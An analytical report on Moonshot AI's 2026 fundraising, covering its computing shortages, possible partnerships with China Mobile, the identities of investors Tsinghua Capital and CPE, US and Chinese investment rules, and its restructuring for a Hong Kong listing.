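Moonshot's clearest need from a partner is computing power. In a post quoted in Mint's *What is Kimi K3?*, the company wrote that demand for K3 in July came close to the limit of its capacity within 48 hours. It paused subscriptions and promised to reopen them in batches. 钛媒体's *Kimi K3爆火引发“算力荒”，“不着急上市”的杨植麒急了？* adds that Moonshot committed all its existing capacity to people who had already subscribed.

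The size of K3 is part of the problem. Even if each of its 2.8 trillion parameters takes up only half a byte, a single copy of the model needs 1,400 gigabytes, the memory of about ten H200s, which are powerful AI chips made by the American company Nvidia. Moonshot also needs memory for each conversation, and more copies of the model as the number of users grows.

Moonshot had a second problem in October, with K3.1 Pro. CNA reported that on 26 October the company apologised for limiting how fast people could use the model and for using up their monthly allowances unnecessarily. It gave subscribers back a quarter of their monthly quota and changed the settings so that the model would write shorter answers and hand fewer tasks to helper programs. The problem was therefore partly due to inefficient software, which more data centres would not have fixed. CNA nevertheless describes it as part of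 wider shortages at Chinese laboratories, which it attributes to American chip export controls.

In July a White House official accused Moonshot of training K3 on Nvidia chips restricted under those controls. am730's *月之暗面開放公眾使用Kimi K3* (2026) identifies him as Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science and technology office, and reports the slightly weaker charge that Moonshot had obtained advanced Nvidia chips. Kratsios cited intelligence, which outsiders cannot check. He also accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Moonshot had not responded to requests for comment by 29 July, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg story.

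The technical information released with K3 does not show which chips trained the model or how Moonshot got them. 聯合新聞網's *月之暗面Kimi K3全面開源 推動生態系布局* reports that the K3 test environment included H200s as well as other companies' chips, but a test shows only which chips can run the model.

The shortages alone give Moonshot a reason to look for capacity in China. If it also relied on restricted chips, its supply is at risk, and a Chinese shareholder with its own data centres becomes more valuable.

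### How much computing China Mobile has

China Mobile's AI computing capacity was 112,700 PFLOPS at the end of June, including rented machines. One PFLOPS is a thousand trillion calculations a second. An H200 chip has a capacity of about one PFLOPS at the precision China Mobile uses for its figure, so the total matches the theoretical capacity of roughly 114,000 H200s. Actual performance would depend on which chips China Mobile has and how well it connects them.

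China Mobile reported that more than 90% of its computing resources in service were already in use. If all its machines were in service, the idle capacity would be less than 11,270 PFLOPS, equivalent to about 11,400 H200s, and spread over many sites. A model like K3 runs best on chips that are close together, so Moonshot could not easily use this idle capacity.

New capacity would help Moonshot more than idle capacity. At the end of 2025, China Mobile had 92,500 PFLOPS of computing capacity and more than 1.5 million standard data-centre racks, according to TelecomLead's *China Mobile Reports Stable Revenue Growth in 2025*. It had added 20,200 PFLOPS in six months, nearly twice its idle capacity. It could promise Moonshot some of the next additions, perhaps if Moonshot committed to paying for them over several years. Chinese chips could handle at least some of Moonshot's computing, since Huawei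 has announced that its Ascend processors can run K3.

Such a contract would also matter to China Mobile, whose business of renting out computing for AI brought in RMB5.3 billion in the first half of the year, or RMB10.6 billion at an annual rate. If Moonshot spent, for illustration, half of its $1 billion in annual recurring revenue on China Mobile's computing, it would pay about RMB3.4 billion a year, roughly a third of what that business now brings in. Moonshot could therefore be one of China Mobile's larger computing customers, even though it is worth little to China Mobile as an investment.

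China Mobile has no known contract to supply Moonshot AI with computing. The supplier that has come forward is Teamsun, a Chinese IT company, which will provide computing for Kimi and help bring it to customers in government, finance and telecoms, as reported in 第一财经's *华胜天成：与月之暗面启动“Kimi登月计划” 将联合成立AI创新团队* (2026).

### Reselling Kimi to companies and government offices

China Mobile serves 33.8 million business and government customers and counts 808,000 of them as key accounts. It could put Kimi on its cloud, sell access as part of a larger contract and pay Moonshot a share. A city office that already buys its phone lines and servers from China Mobile might find this easier than opening an account with a start-up. The arrangement would save Moonshot the cost of a national sales force.

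China Mobile has a very similar agreement with Zhipu. The two companies signed it in November to cooperate on Chinese-made computing, model services and sales, according to 每经网's *中国移动与智谱（Z.ai）正式签署合作协议* (2026). China Mobile's cloud platform will include Zhipu's GLM models.

China Mobile's agreement with Zhipu, a Moonshot competitor, weakens the idea that it bought Moonshot shares to secure a supply of models, because it could get a model for its platform by signing a contract. The agreement doesn't rule out a later one with Moonshot, since MoMA is meant to offer many models. China Mobile could also host Kimi without any agreement, because Moonshot publishes the weights, though Moonshot might then earn nothing from it.

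Moonshot has meanwhile recruited other companies to sell Kimi. In September it named the first members of its enterprise programme, which sends engineers to work on customers' premises. The Standard's *Moonshot AI unveils partner program, driving custom AI integration* names Chinasoft International, Kingsoft Cloud and AsiaInfo. AsiaInfo, which makes software for telecoms operators, signed with Moonshot on 20 August and became a preferred partner for this work, according to *亚信科技×月之暗面* (2026) on the financial site 中金在线.

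AsiaInfo is the closest to a working link between China Mobile and Moonshot. China Mobile has long been one of AsiaInfo's main customers and bought about a fifth of its shares in 2020. AsiaInfo could bring Kimi into China Mobile's systems, for example to write software or answer billing questions. Nobody has announced such a project, and AsiaInfo would be a natural partner for Moonshot even if China Mobile owned no Moonshot shares.

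### Reaching phone subscribers

The most ambitious forecast comes from Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, quoted in the China Daily article *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups* (Cheng, 2026). Wang said that cooperation "could eventually embed Kimi's AI agent capabilities into telecom services", which would give Moonshot access to hundreds of millions of users and steadier computing. Later accounts could easily mistake this for a description of the deal, but it was an outside researcher's forecast, made while the round was still closing, and no product has followed.

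China Mobile had 1.014 billion mobile customers at the end of September, according to 經濟通's *中國移動(00941)第三季盈利273億人幣跌12%，首三季盈利跌近8%*, and 340 million people use its app each month. It could include a Kimi subscription in a phone plan, as operators often do with video services. Alternatively, it could keep Lingxi as the name people see and send harder questions to Kimi. This option would suit China Mobile better because the company would keep the relationship with the customer.

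Either version would require more computing capacity first. If only 1% of China Mobile's customers took up an offer, Moonshot would gain about 10 million users. It could hardly have served that many more in July, when it had to turn away people willing to pay. A distribution deal makes sense only if China Mobile also supplies the machines, or after Moonshot solves its shortage another way.

### American restrictions on China Mobile

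The United States has treated China Mobile as a security risk for years, largely because the Chinese government controls it. US measures against the company differ in what they prohibit.

| American measure | What it does to China Mobile | Does a minority stake extend it to Moonshot? |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms licence refused, 2019 | Keeps its American subsidiary from carrying international traffic to and from the United States as a licensed operator | No |
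| Telecoms regulator's security list, 2022 | Bars American operators from spending federal subsidies on its subsidiary's services | No |
| New York delisting, 2021 | Ended trading in its shares on the New York Stock Exchange | No |
| Treasury investment list, 2021 | Bars Americans from trading its listed shares and bonds | No, it applies to the companies named |
| Pentagon list of Chinese military companies | Bars the department from contracts with listed companies and companies they control, from 30 June 2026 | No, unless China Mobile controls Moonshot |

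The delisting followed a 2020 presidential order banning investment in companies that the Pentagon linked to the Chinese military. In 2021 the next administration replaced the order and applied the ban to companies on a Treasury list instead. China Mobile was on both the Treasury and Pentagon lists in early 2025, but Washington revises them, so the company's status may have changed since then.

China Mobile's stake in Moonshot is too small for any of these measures to apply to Moonshot automatically. It could have bought at most 9% in May, which would have fallen to 8.1% after the July round. Yang holds more than half of the Beijing company. The Treasury also has harsher sanctions, which freeze a company's assets and extend to any business in which sanctioned owners together hold at least 50%. China Mobile's place on the investment list does not have that effect.

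Washington could still restrict Moonshot directly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July, amid the accusations about K3, that he was considering sanctions on the company, am730 reported. American officials might cite China Mobile's stake to justify this, but would not need to. The Pentagon added Alibaba to its list in June, so Moonshot would have a shareholder on that list even if China Mobile sold its stake.

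### Whether foreign customers might leave

China Mobile's stake could hurt Moonshot's business abroad. Moonshot's overseas revenue overtook its Chinese revenue in February 2026, and more than 70% of its new users after the K3 launch came from outside China, according to Sacra. A foreign bank or government office might accept a model from a private Chinese start-up but hesitate if a state-owned telecoms company is a shareholder.

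The US House Select Committee on China previously objected to links between DeepSeek's infrastructure and China Mobile in *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek*, out of concern about where data might travel. Owning shares in Moonshot does not give China Mobile access to what customers type into Kimi, but running Kimi on its servers might. The computing that makes China Mobile attractive as a partner could therefore hurt Moonshot's foreign sales more than the investment does.

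Congress has so far pressed Moonshot's American customers without citing China Mobile. In April, before the investment was reported, two House committees wrote to Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor and reportedly built one of its models on a Moonshot model. The House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026) raises objections that would apply to Moonshot whoever owned it: the risk that Chinese law could force Chinese AI companies to hand over data, hidden weaknesses in their models, and the copying of American models.

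In July the committees wrote to the delivery company DoorDash about its use of Kimi K2.6, the version named in Tolomia's *House lawmakers are pressing DoorDash* (2026). China Mobile had been a Moonshot shareholder for two months by then, but the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026) still doesn't mention it. The tone is also milder. The committees accepted that companies may choose Chinese models because they are cheap and easy to adapt, and asked for safeguards in sensitive uses.

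Cursor adopted K3 in July, although its owner was already under investigation and China Mobile's investment was public. This is the best available evidence that the stake has not deterred customers, but Cursor is only one software company, and a defence contractor might decide differently.

Moonshot can also keep its foreign business apart from China Mobile. Nebius, Baseten and Fireworks, which run AI models for customers outside China, all offered K3 when Moonshot released its weights, so their customers don't have to send data to Moonshot's servers. In October Moonshot advertised a sales job in Singapore. A Reuters report on the job, *China's Moonshot AI to operate in Singapore, jobs post shows* (The Straits Times, 2026), named China Mobile among the company's backers, so a careful buyer there will probably ask which computers Kimi runs on.

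## Tsinghua Capital and CPE Yuanfeng, the two investment firms

Tsinghua Capital and CPE are investment firms, which raise money from others, buy shares with it and try to sell them at a profit. Meituan and China Mobile could also gain from working with Moonshot, but an investment firm gains mainly from the shares. It is harder to say who backs the two firms. Tsinghua is a state university and CPE once carried the name of a state-owned group, so readers could easily take both firms for arms of the Chinese government.

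### Which firm is Tsinghua Capital?

Tsinghua Capital, named in iAfrica, and Tsing Ventures, named in Song and Yicai Global (2026), are almost certainly the same firm, because the three lists of investors otherwise match. None of the three articles gives the firm's Chinese name, which would have made it much easier to trace.

Moonshot has not confirmed the list. On 29 June it said that it had not hired or authorised any outside firm to advise on its fundraising, according to 财经网's *月之暗面发布融资事宜严正声明* (2026). This doesn't contradict Huafeng, because Huafeng had worked for some of the buyers.

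The leading candidate is Shuimu Capital (水木资本), a Beijing venture capital firm founded in 2015. Fundable lists its English name as Tsing Ventures. *Shuimu* ("water and trees") comes from an old line of poetry that also contains the word Tsinghua, and people in China associate it with Tsinghua University's campus. A translator could easily have turned the firm's name into "Tsinghua Capital".

Shuimu usually invests in much smaller rounds than Moonshot's. Unicorn Nest's *Tsing Ventures* counts 29 investments, mostly in young companies, in rounds that averaged $9 million. The May round was more than 200 times that size. Shuimu could still have afforded a small part of it, since Fundable estimates that the firm manages over RMB10 billion (about $1.4 billion). An investment of $20 million would have bought 0.1% of Moonshot.

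The directories describe the firm very differently. Fundable lists two investments, while Altss' *Tsing Ventures* lists 48, including a 2021 investment in Tashan Tech, which makes touch sensors for robots. According to Altss, the firm also offers investment banking and management consulting. Premier Alts' *Tsing Ventures* describes it as a fund of funds, which invests its clients' money in other firms' funds. Unicorn Nest names Jason Tang as the firm's founder.

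The other candidates are among the funds that developed around Tsinghua Holdings, a state-owned company that held the university's businesses. Waveup mentions Tsinghua Holdings Capital, CompassList's *THG Ventures* describes a second fund manager, and TeaserClub's *Tsing Capital* describes a third.

| Candidate | Reported link with the university | Points in favour | Points against |
|---|---|---|---|
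| Shuimu Capital (Tsing Ventures) | "Linked", "supported" or "affiliated" | Has the exact name that Song and Yicai Global use | Usually invests in much smaller rounds |
| Tsinghua Holdings Capital | Part of the Tsinghua Holdings family | Similar to TechCrunch's name; backs larger companies | Does not match "Tsing Ventures" |
| THG Ventures | "The VC arm" of the university | Team has long invested in yuan | Matches neither name |
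| Tsing Capital | Investment arm of Tsinghua Holdings | Resembles both names | Specialises in clean energy and the environment |

Shuimu is the most likely of the four, but the identification is based on an English name and could be wrong. Moonshot's listing prospectus should show which firm it is.

None of these descriptions shows that Tsinghua University owns any part of Shuimu. "Supported by" could mean that the university holds shares, or only that the founder studied there. When the university announced its first alumni seed fund, for example, graduates provided the basic RMB30 million, and Tsinghua Holdings took part and supported the fund. For the other three candidates, the directories may be out of date. In 2022 the university transferred Tsinghua Holdings to the government of Sichuan province under a national programme to separate universities from their businesses. A fund that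 stayed with Tsinghua Holdings would now be linked to Sichuan's government instead of the university.

Tsinghua Capital may also have invested through someone else's fund, as a fund of funds normally does. This would explain why an adviser to the buyers named it while LatePost and the later fund-raising document did not. Buyers seem to have invested in Moonshot indirectly, since the June statement warned shareholders not to transfer their shares through special-purpose companies or nominees without Moonshot's approval. The statement named no firm, and there is no sign it was aimed at Tsinghua Capital.

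### Moonshot and Tsinghua University

Moonshot's personal links with Tsinghua University are much better documented. Its founders studied there, and Yang also taught there. As a student, he worked with Tang Jie, the computer scientist who later co-founded Zhipu.

Links of this kind are common in Chinese AI. In February 2025, the news magazine *The Wire China* listed 52 leading figures in the field, five of whom worked at Tsinghua at the time, according to WireScreen. Such links may have helped Moonshot meet an investor with the same background, but many other start-ups could have used them too.

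Zhipu shows what ownership by the university looks like. The company grew out of Tsinghua's computer science department, and its listing prospectus put the university's stake at 3.5%. At Zhipu's market value on the day of Huafeng's post, that stake was worth about $2 billion:

3.5% × $55.9 billion = $1.96 billion

WireScreen does not name the university among the owners of Moonshot's Beijing company, though its published list is incomplete and covers only that company. On the available evidence, the university has a large financial interest in Moonshot's competitor and none in Moonshot. Nobody has shown that the university can direct Tsinghua Capital's investments, but if it could, it would have had some reason to keep the firm from investing in Moonshot.

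### CPE's origins in CITIC

CPE is easier to identify because etnet's *【ＡＩ】月之暗面將完成20億美元融資，美團龍珠領投出資超2億美元* (2026), published on 6 May, gave its old Chinese name, 中信產業基金, beside the new one. The first two characters stand for CITIC, a conglomerate owned by the central government. CITIC's brokerage, CITIC Securities, set up the firm in 2008 as CITIC Private Equity. The firm later changed its name to CPE Yuanfeng.

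Journalists still describe CPE's connection to CITIC differently. Song places it in the past, describing CPE as "formerly known as CITIC Private Equity", while Yicai Global calls the firm "Citic-backed", which suggests the connection is current.

Both descriptions could be right, because a private equity firm has two sets of backers. The management company, which has its own shareholders, chooses the investments and earns fees and a share of the profits. The money it invests comes from separate funds, whose investors are typically pension funds, insurers, companies and rich families. The government can own part of the management company, supply money to a fund, or both.

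CITIC Securities brought other shareholders into the management company soon after founding it, and for years reported a stake of 35%. CITIC in turn owns about a fifth of CITIC Securities. If both figures still hold, CITIC's indirect interest in CPE's management company is small:

35% × 20% = 7%

CITIC Securities could have more influence than this suggests, since 35% is a large block of votes. It is still short of a majority.

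CPE's funds may have closer ties to the government than the company that manages them does. For example, the national pension fund invested in CPE's first yuan fund. But the reports on the May round do not specify which of CPE's funds bought the Moonshot shares, and each fund has different investors.

"State-backed" is therefore too strong for CPE without further evidence. It is a private equity firm founded by a state-owned group, and government money may or may not have paid for its Moonshot shares. Bloomberg seems to make a similar distinction. In July it described two Moonshot shareholders, China Mobile and a Beijing city fund for AI, as state-owned, according to 張 in *月之暗面完成273億元融資 上足「子彈」準備同馬斯克拗手瓜？*. CPE is not on that list, though the list may be incomplete.

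### CPE's size and earlier deals

The Next Web calls CPE one of China's largest private equity vehicles. It manages more than RMB100 billion, at least ten times Fundable's figure for Shuimu, and invests in many industries. Its best-known early technology deals were in consumer apps. It put $60 million into the taxi-hailing company Didi in 2014, and in 2015 it joined a $350 million round for Ele.me, then one of Meituan's main rivals in food delivery. In 2026 it followed Meituan's venture arm into Moonshot.

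In November 2025 CPE agreed to invest $350 million in Burger King's China business for a stake of about 83%. The same sum would have bought 1.75% of Moonshot in May, more than Long-Z's 1%. The size of CPE's investment in Moonshot is not public, but CPE is one of the few named backers that could have supplied a substantial part of the $1.8 billion that did not come from Long-Z.

CPE's Moonshot deal is quite different from its Burger King deal. A private equity firm that controls a company can replace its managers, open more restaurants and decide when to sell. At Moonshot, Yang holds more than half of the Beijing company, so unless CPE negotiated special rights, it can do little except choose a good price and wait.

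### What the firms can offer besides cash

**Yuan-denominated money** is probably the most useful thing a Chinese investment firm could bring. A fund that has raised yuan can buy shares in Moonshot's Beijing company directly, but it would need permission to move the money out of China to buy shares in the Cayman Islands company. As Moonshot prepared to dismantle its offshore structure, it needed more investors who could own shares in the Beijing company. 張 reports that the change was meant to open the way to domestic funding.

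Moonshot's need is therefore documented, but no report documents the two firms' part in meeting it. CPE has raised both yuan and dollar funds, and no report gives the currency it used in May. The Chinese company register has not clarified this so far. 证券时报's *月之暗面注册资本增至1157.53万元 增幅达417.09%* reported on 24 September that the Beijing company had increased its registered capital from RMB2.2 million to RMB11.6 million. Registered capital is a formal amount entered in the register, usually far below what investors paid. The report names three shareholders, Yang, Zhou and a Shenzhen investment fund, and indicates that there are others.

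CPE's other obvious strength is its experience with listings. A large private equity firm has usually taken several companies public and knows what regulators are likely to ask about accounts and ownership. But Moonshot could buy much the same knowledge from the banks it had been talking to since March.

CPE might help more with official approval. *消息称月之暗面将完成Pre-IPO融资，正调整公司架构* (杨, 2026) summarises an August *Financial Times* report that Moonshot was bringing in investors with state backgrounds, hoping to get permission to list. If Moonshot already had this aim in May, CPE's history with CITIC could have appealed to it. But the summary does not mention CPE, which had joined three months earlier, and gives no evidence that such shareholders make approval more likely.

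**Introductions** to customers and investors are harder to value. CPE could recommend Kimi to the companies it owns, and a restaurant chain might well use it for customer service, but neither firm has announced such a deal. Moonshot needed little help finding investors, at least by the summer. For its last private round, it accepted only institutions managing at least $500 million as direct shareholders, according to 聯合新聞網's *G輪集資好搶手 月之暗面估值暴增1.7倍*. Shuimu would have qualified, based on Fundable's figure.

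### Buying shares before a listing

The simplest explanation for both investments is that the firms expected Moonshot to list soon. A private equity fund usually has to pay its investors back within about ten years, so it needs to turn its shares into cash. Selling a small stake in a private company can be slow, and Moonshot can block the sale. Once Moonshot is listed, the fund can sell to anyone on the exchange.

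If one of the firms put $100 million into the May round, half as much as Long-Z, its shares would have been worth about $225 million in October on the same assumptions as for Long-Z. That would be a paper profit of $125 million. Fund managers commonly keep a fifth of the profit, or $25 million here, and the rest goes to the fund's investors.

The firm also has a wide margin of safety because it bought early. It breaks even if Moonshot is worth about $22 billion ($100 million divided by 0.45%, its stake after the July round), or slightly more after dilution from later rounds. If Moonshot listed at half its October valuation, the May investors would still make money, while investors in the last private round would lose half their money.

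Most of this gain probably came from the release of K3 in July. A person who follows trading in Moonshot's shares told the Chinese press that K3 was the main reason for the higher valuation, 聯合新聞網 reported. In May, the firms could see Moonshot's sales growth and the high market values of Zhipu and MiniMax, but they could not know how well K3 would do, so their profit is partly luck and its size is weak evidence of what they expected when they invested.

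The two firms will also have to wait to sell their shares. Moonshot plans to list in the first quarter of 2027, according to Zaobao's *月之暗面估值达500亿美元 拟明年初赴港上市*. Zaobao's *消息：月之暗面秘密申请港股IPO 拟募资30亿美元* reports that Moonshot gave up its offshore registration before applying to list, and it is now registered in mainland China. Chinese company law bars shareholders of mainland-registered companies from selling shares issued before a listing until a year after trading begins. Tsinghua Capital and CPE could therefore sell on the exchange in early 2028 at the earliest, and their return will depend on Moonshot's value then.

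## Chinese rules on American capital and offshore companies

Every investor named in the May round is Chinese. In the weeks before it, Chinese agencies had reportedly told Moonshot to refuse American money. The securities regulator was also pressing companies that wanted to list in Hong Kong to do so through a mainland company. Either could explain why Moonshot turned to Meituan, China Mobile and CPE, but that depends on their timing, because Moonshot was already looking for money in March.

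### The April guidance

On 24 April 2026 Bloomberg reported that the NDRC, China's state planner, and other agencies had told several private technology firms to reject American money unless the government explicitly approved it. They gave this guidance "in recent weeks", according to Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026). Moonshot and StepFun, another Chinese AI laboratory, were among the firms that received it. Reuters' *China to curb US investment in tech companies, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) adds that regulators decided on similar limits for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

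The report rests on unnamed sources, and Bloomberg cited a single person for Moonshot's place on the list. The NDRC, Moonshot and StepFun did not immediately respond to Reuters, and the Chinese embassy in Washington said it was not familiar with the matter.

Without a published text, it is unclear what counts as American money. Shares bought directly by an American venture firm would certainly count. But American pension funds and university endowments have also put money into Chinese-run venture funds, and "American origin" could cover that money too. Moonshot has several shareholders that invest in dollars, including 5Y Capital, IDG and HSG (formerly Sequoia Capital China). Under the wider reading, some of them might have needed approval to buy more shares.

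The guidance was probably not a complete ban. In June the video company Kuaishou was negotiating with General Atlantic, an American investment firm, to lead a round of more than $2 billion for its AI business, according to Bloomberg Law's *General Atlantic in Talks to Lead Round for China’s Kling AI* (2026). Either Kuaishou expected approval or the agencies had not given it the same instructions.

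### The order against Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, began in China. The American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in it in spring 2025, and critics objected to American capital funding a Chinese competitor. Manus then shrank its Chinese offices, moved its headquarters and senior researchers to Singapore, and blocked Chinese visitors from its website. By the time Meta announced in December 2025 that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion, Manus was formally a Singaporean company. *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026), by the law firm Withers, recounts this history.

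In a one-line announcement on 27 April 2026, the NDRC's foreign investment review office blocked the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. China had not publicly blocked a foreign acquisition on these grounds since its review rules took effect in 2021.

The order alarmed investors mainly because moving abroad had not protected Manus. *The Manus Decision* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, concludes that the NDRC looked at where engineers had developed the technology and disregarded where the company was registered. Moonshot's staff were still in Beijing, so its Cayman Islands company offered even less protection.

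The review rules also require foreign investors in sectors such as important information technology to file for review before closing if they will own more than half of a company or, even without a majority, gain significant influence over its decisions, staff, finances or technology. A passive 1% stake would probably not require a filing, but one with a board seat and vetoes might.

Withers explains that many foreign investors had seen little point in filing because the rules set no specific penalty for not filing. At worst, the office could make them restore the company to its earlier state, as it did with Manus. By early September Manus was operating independently again, according to a headline beside TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026).

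Lawyers disagree about whether Manus had also broken China's export rules. Withers thinks regulators probably classed its agent software as a restricted technology. Morgan Lewis says the export list has no entry for language models or agents, and that the closest entry covers recommendation algorithms. If Morgan Lewis is right, an investor in a company like Moonshot cannot look up in advance whether the government will object. The investor could ask for a review, but a full one can take about 150 working days, or seven months. Moonshot raised money in February, May and July, so an American investor that applied in February could have missed both later rounds.

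### American limits on the same investments

American investors also had to comply with a US Treasury rule, in effect since January 2025, that restricts their investment in Chinese companies working on advanced chips, quantum technology and AI. It bans some investments and requires investors to notify the Treasury of others.

The rule bans investments in developers of AI models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, and requires notification above 10^23. It also bans investments in developers of models intended for military use or mass surveillance, regardless of how much computation was used to train them.

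A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters active at once, multiplied by the number of tokens in the training data. Moonshot's technical report on the first K2 model gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens:

6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion = about 3 × 10^24 calculations

K2 was therefore well above the threshold for notification but below the one for a ban. Moonshot then trained K2.5 on about as many tokens again, doubling the figure. K3, which Moonshot was probably already training in May, is nearly three times as large as K2 and may well have exceeded the threshold for a ban.

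An American fund would have had to make this judgement itself, because the Treasury does not clear investments in advance. The COINS Act, which put the restrictions into law at the end of 2025, directs the Treasury to start giving advisory opinions, but Morgan Lewis wrote in May 2026 that the Treasury had not yet done so. Many American funds would probably have stayed away from Moonshot even if the NDRC had given no guidance.

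The Treasury's rule exempts most purchases of publicly traded shares, so Americans may find it easier to invest after Moonshot lists. *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls* (Constantin, 2026) points out that American export controls targeted chips but not capital, and that Western banks are working on the listing.

### Pressure to list through a mainland company

Bankers use the term "red chip" for a Chinese business under an offshore holding company, such as Moonshot's. Chinese law limits foreign ownership in some industries, including parts of the internet business, so offshore companies in those industries often control the mainland company through contracts instead of owning it. Moonshot had this arrangement, which is called a variable interest entity (VIE). The alternative to a red chip is to list the mainland company itself in Hong Kong by selling H-shares.

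The CSRC, China's securities regulator, has not banned VIEs. But in March 2026 it said it had told certain companies registered abroad to dismantle their offshore structures, according to Invezz's *Chinese AI startup StepFun to drop offshore structure for IPO* (2026). It gave concerns about ownership transparency as one reason. Regulators also worry that foreigners could obtain strategic technology and sensitive data.

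Approval data give a better idea of the pressure on VIEs than the CSRC's statements do. According to Caixin's *Why China Is Cooling on VIE Structures* (2026), only 28 (6%) of the 470 overseas listings cleared since the current system began in 2023 used a VIE. Those listings took 475 days to clear, compared with 252 and 190 days for other types of company. These figures come from an AI-generated digest on Caixin's page and may contain errors.

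One lawyer in Beijing estimated that regulators had asked 70% to 80% of applicants to dismantle their red-chip structures, according to the Financial Times' *Chinese companies rush to dismantle ‘red-chip’ structures*. Withers reports that only one red-chip company got clearance to list in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2026, compared with about 20 in a similar period of 2025. Bankers and lawyers told the Financial Times that the NDRC could also block some of these listings.

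The legal form also affects which investors can easily buy in. State-owned shareholders need government permission to invest abroad, including to buy shares in a Cayman company whose whole business is in China. Caixin's *China’s Scrutiny of Offshore Listing Structure Clouds AI Firms’ IPO Paths* (2026) gives this as one reason a VIE was awkward for StepFun, which has many state-linked backers. StepFun turned its Shanghai company into a joint-stock company on 3 April. It would likewise be easier for China Mobile to hold shares in Moonshot if Moonshot were a mainland company.

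### Moonshot's restructuring, step by step

Moonshot first asked for a waiver to keep its offshore structure. It had more to lose than StepFun because it had raised more than $2.2 billion offshore, from Alibaba, Tencent, HSG, Meituan and others. Caixin listed these investors on 21 April, two weeks before the first reports of the May round, which is good evidence that Meituan was already a shareholder. Yang held 79% of the Beijing company at the time because most of the investors had bought their shares in the Cayman company.

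The waiver began to look unlikely, according to The Next Web's *$20bn Kimi developer Moonshot abandons VIE structure for HK listing*. Waiting for it would have been risky. A Shanghai lawyer told the Financial Times that many Chinese start-ups have promised to buy back investors' shares if they fail to list by a certain date. It is not known whether Moonshot had done so.

Moonshot had given up on the waiver by the time it emailed shareholders in May. Funds that invest in dollars would not have to leave. CnTechPost reports that Moonshot planned a joint venture in which both foreign and Chinese backers could hold shares.

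In late July the Beijing company became a joint-stock company, the form it needs to sell shares to the public, and Yang became its chairman, 聯合新聞網 reported. Moonshot had also asked investors to approve a resolution on the listing, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough*.

By August, Yang's share of the Beijing company had fallen from 79% to 51.8%. If Yang sold no shares, this means the company had issued new ones to others:

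1 − (51.8% ÷ 79%) = about 34% of the enlarged company

In August Moonshot was still deciding how to move the foreign investors' holdings onshore. The investors could set up investment companies inside China, or sell their old shares back and reinvest through new Chinese entities, according to the Russian technology site Ferra's summary of a Financial Times report.

Moonshot filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing in early September. The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* credits the news to LatePost. Moonshot declined to comment, but it had called an earlier rumour of an August filing untrue. A week later, it was reportedly considering a second listing in Shanghai because it needed cash and the queue of companies waiting to list in Hong Kong was long (Ruberry, 2026, *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*).

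Reuters' sources said in September that Moonshot had had to unwind its offshore structure before filing, as The Straits Times reported. But the *Wall Street Journal* reported in November that the work was only nearing completion. According to wallstreet-online's *50 Milliarden*, which summarises that report, Moonshot was buying back investors' Cayman shares so that they could put the money into the Beijing company. Before September, the Beijing company had most likely become the one to be listed, but moving the foreign shareholders into it took longer.

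### What the change costs

Caixin estimates that dismantling a VIE can delay a listing by six to twelve months. Counting from the May email, Moonshot would finish the process between November 2026 and May 2027. The timing in the *Wall Street Journal*'s report is near the early end of that range.

The taxes are harder to estimate. Caixin lists a 10% withholding tax, possibly a 10% tax on indirect transfers of Chinese assets, and 20% on founders' income. Suppose a foreign fund paid $20 million for its Cayman shares and Moonshot buys them back for $100 million, with a 10% tax on the gain:

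tax = 10% × ($100 million − $20 million) = $8 million

The fund has $92 million left to put into the Beijing company. Its new stake will be 8% smaller than the old one unless it adds $8 million of its own. A lower buyback price would reduce the tax, though tax officials can challenge a price far below market value.

Moonshot also needs cash for the buybacks before investors return it. According to Caixin, companies solve this with bridge financing or circular deals, in which the same money goes round several times. An investor that buys directly into the Beijing company avoids these steps, so mainland investors were simpler for Moonshot to bring in.

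### The listing in late November

Moonshot was still aiming to list in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027 and raise as much as $5 billion, up from the $3 billion a Reuters source gave in September, but the market had become much less favourable. Shares in Z.AI had fallen more than 85% from their June peak and MiniMax was trading below its issue price, according to The Straits Times' *China’s next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO*. The Financial Times had reported, citing three unnamed people, that the CSRC had informally instructed banks about pausing listings. Moonshot could therefore have to wait even if it met the CSRC's demands on structure.

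### When talks on the May round began

If Moonshot had agreed the May round with its investors before the NDRC gave its guidance, the guidance cannot explain who they were.

| Date in 2026 | Regulators | Moonshot's fundraising |
|---|---|---|
| January | CSRC begins blocking some red-chip listings | |
| 17 February | | A round of more than $700 million nears completion |
| 14 March | | Bloomberg reports talks at a valuation of about $18 billion |
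| 26 March | | Still seeking up to $1 billion at that valuation |
| 24 April | Bloomberg reports the NDRC's guidance | |
| 27 April | NDRC blocks Meta's purchase of Manus | |
| 6 May | | LatePost reports that the $2 billion round is nearly complete |

The talks most likely began on or shortly before 14 March, when Bloomberg's *Chinese AI start-up Moonshot seeking funds at US$18 bil valuation* reported that Moonshot had begun discussions on raising up to $1 billion. The May round was probably an enlarged version of this one, since the price matches and Verdict places the planned $1 billion raise immediately before the May deal. The Russian edition of Inc. states that the May round completed the planned expansion, but gives no source.

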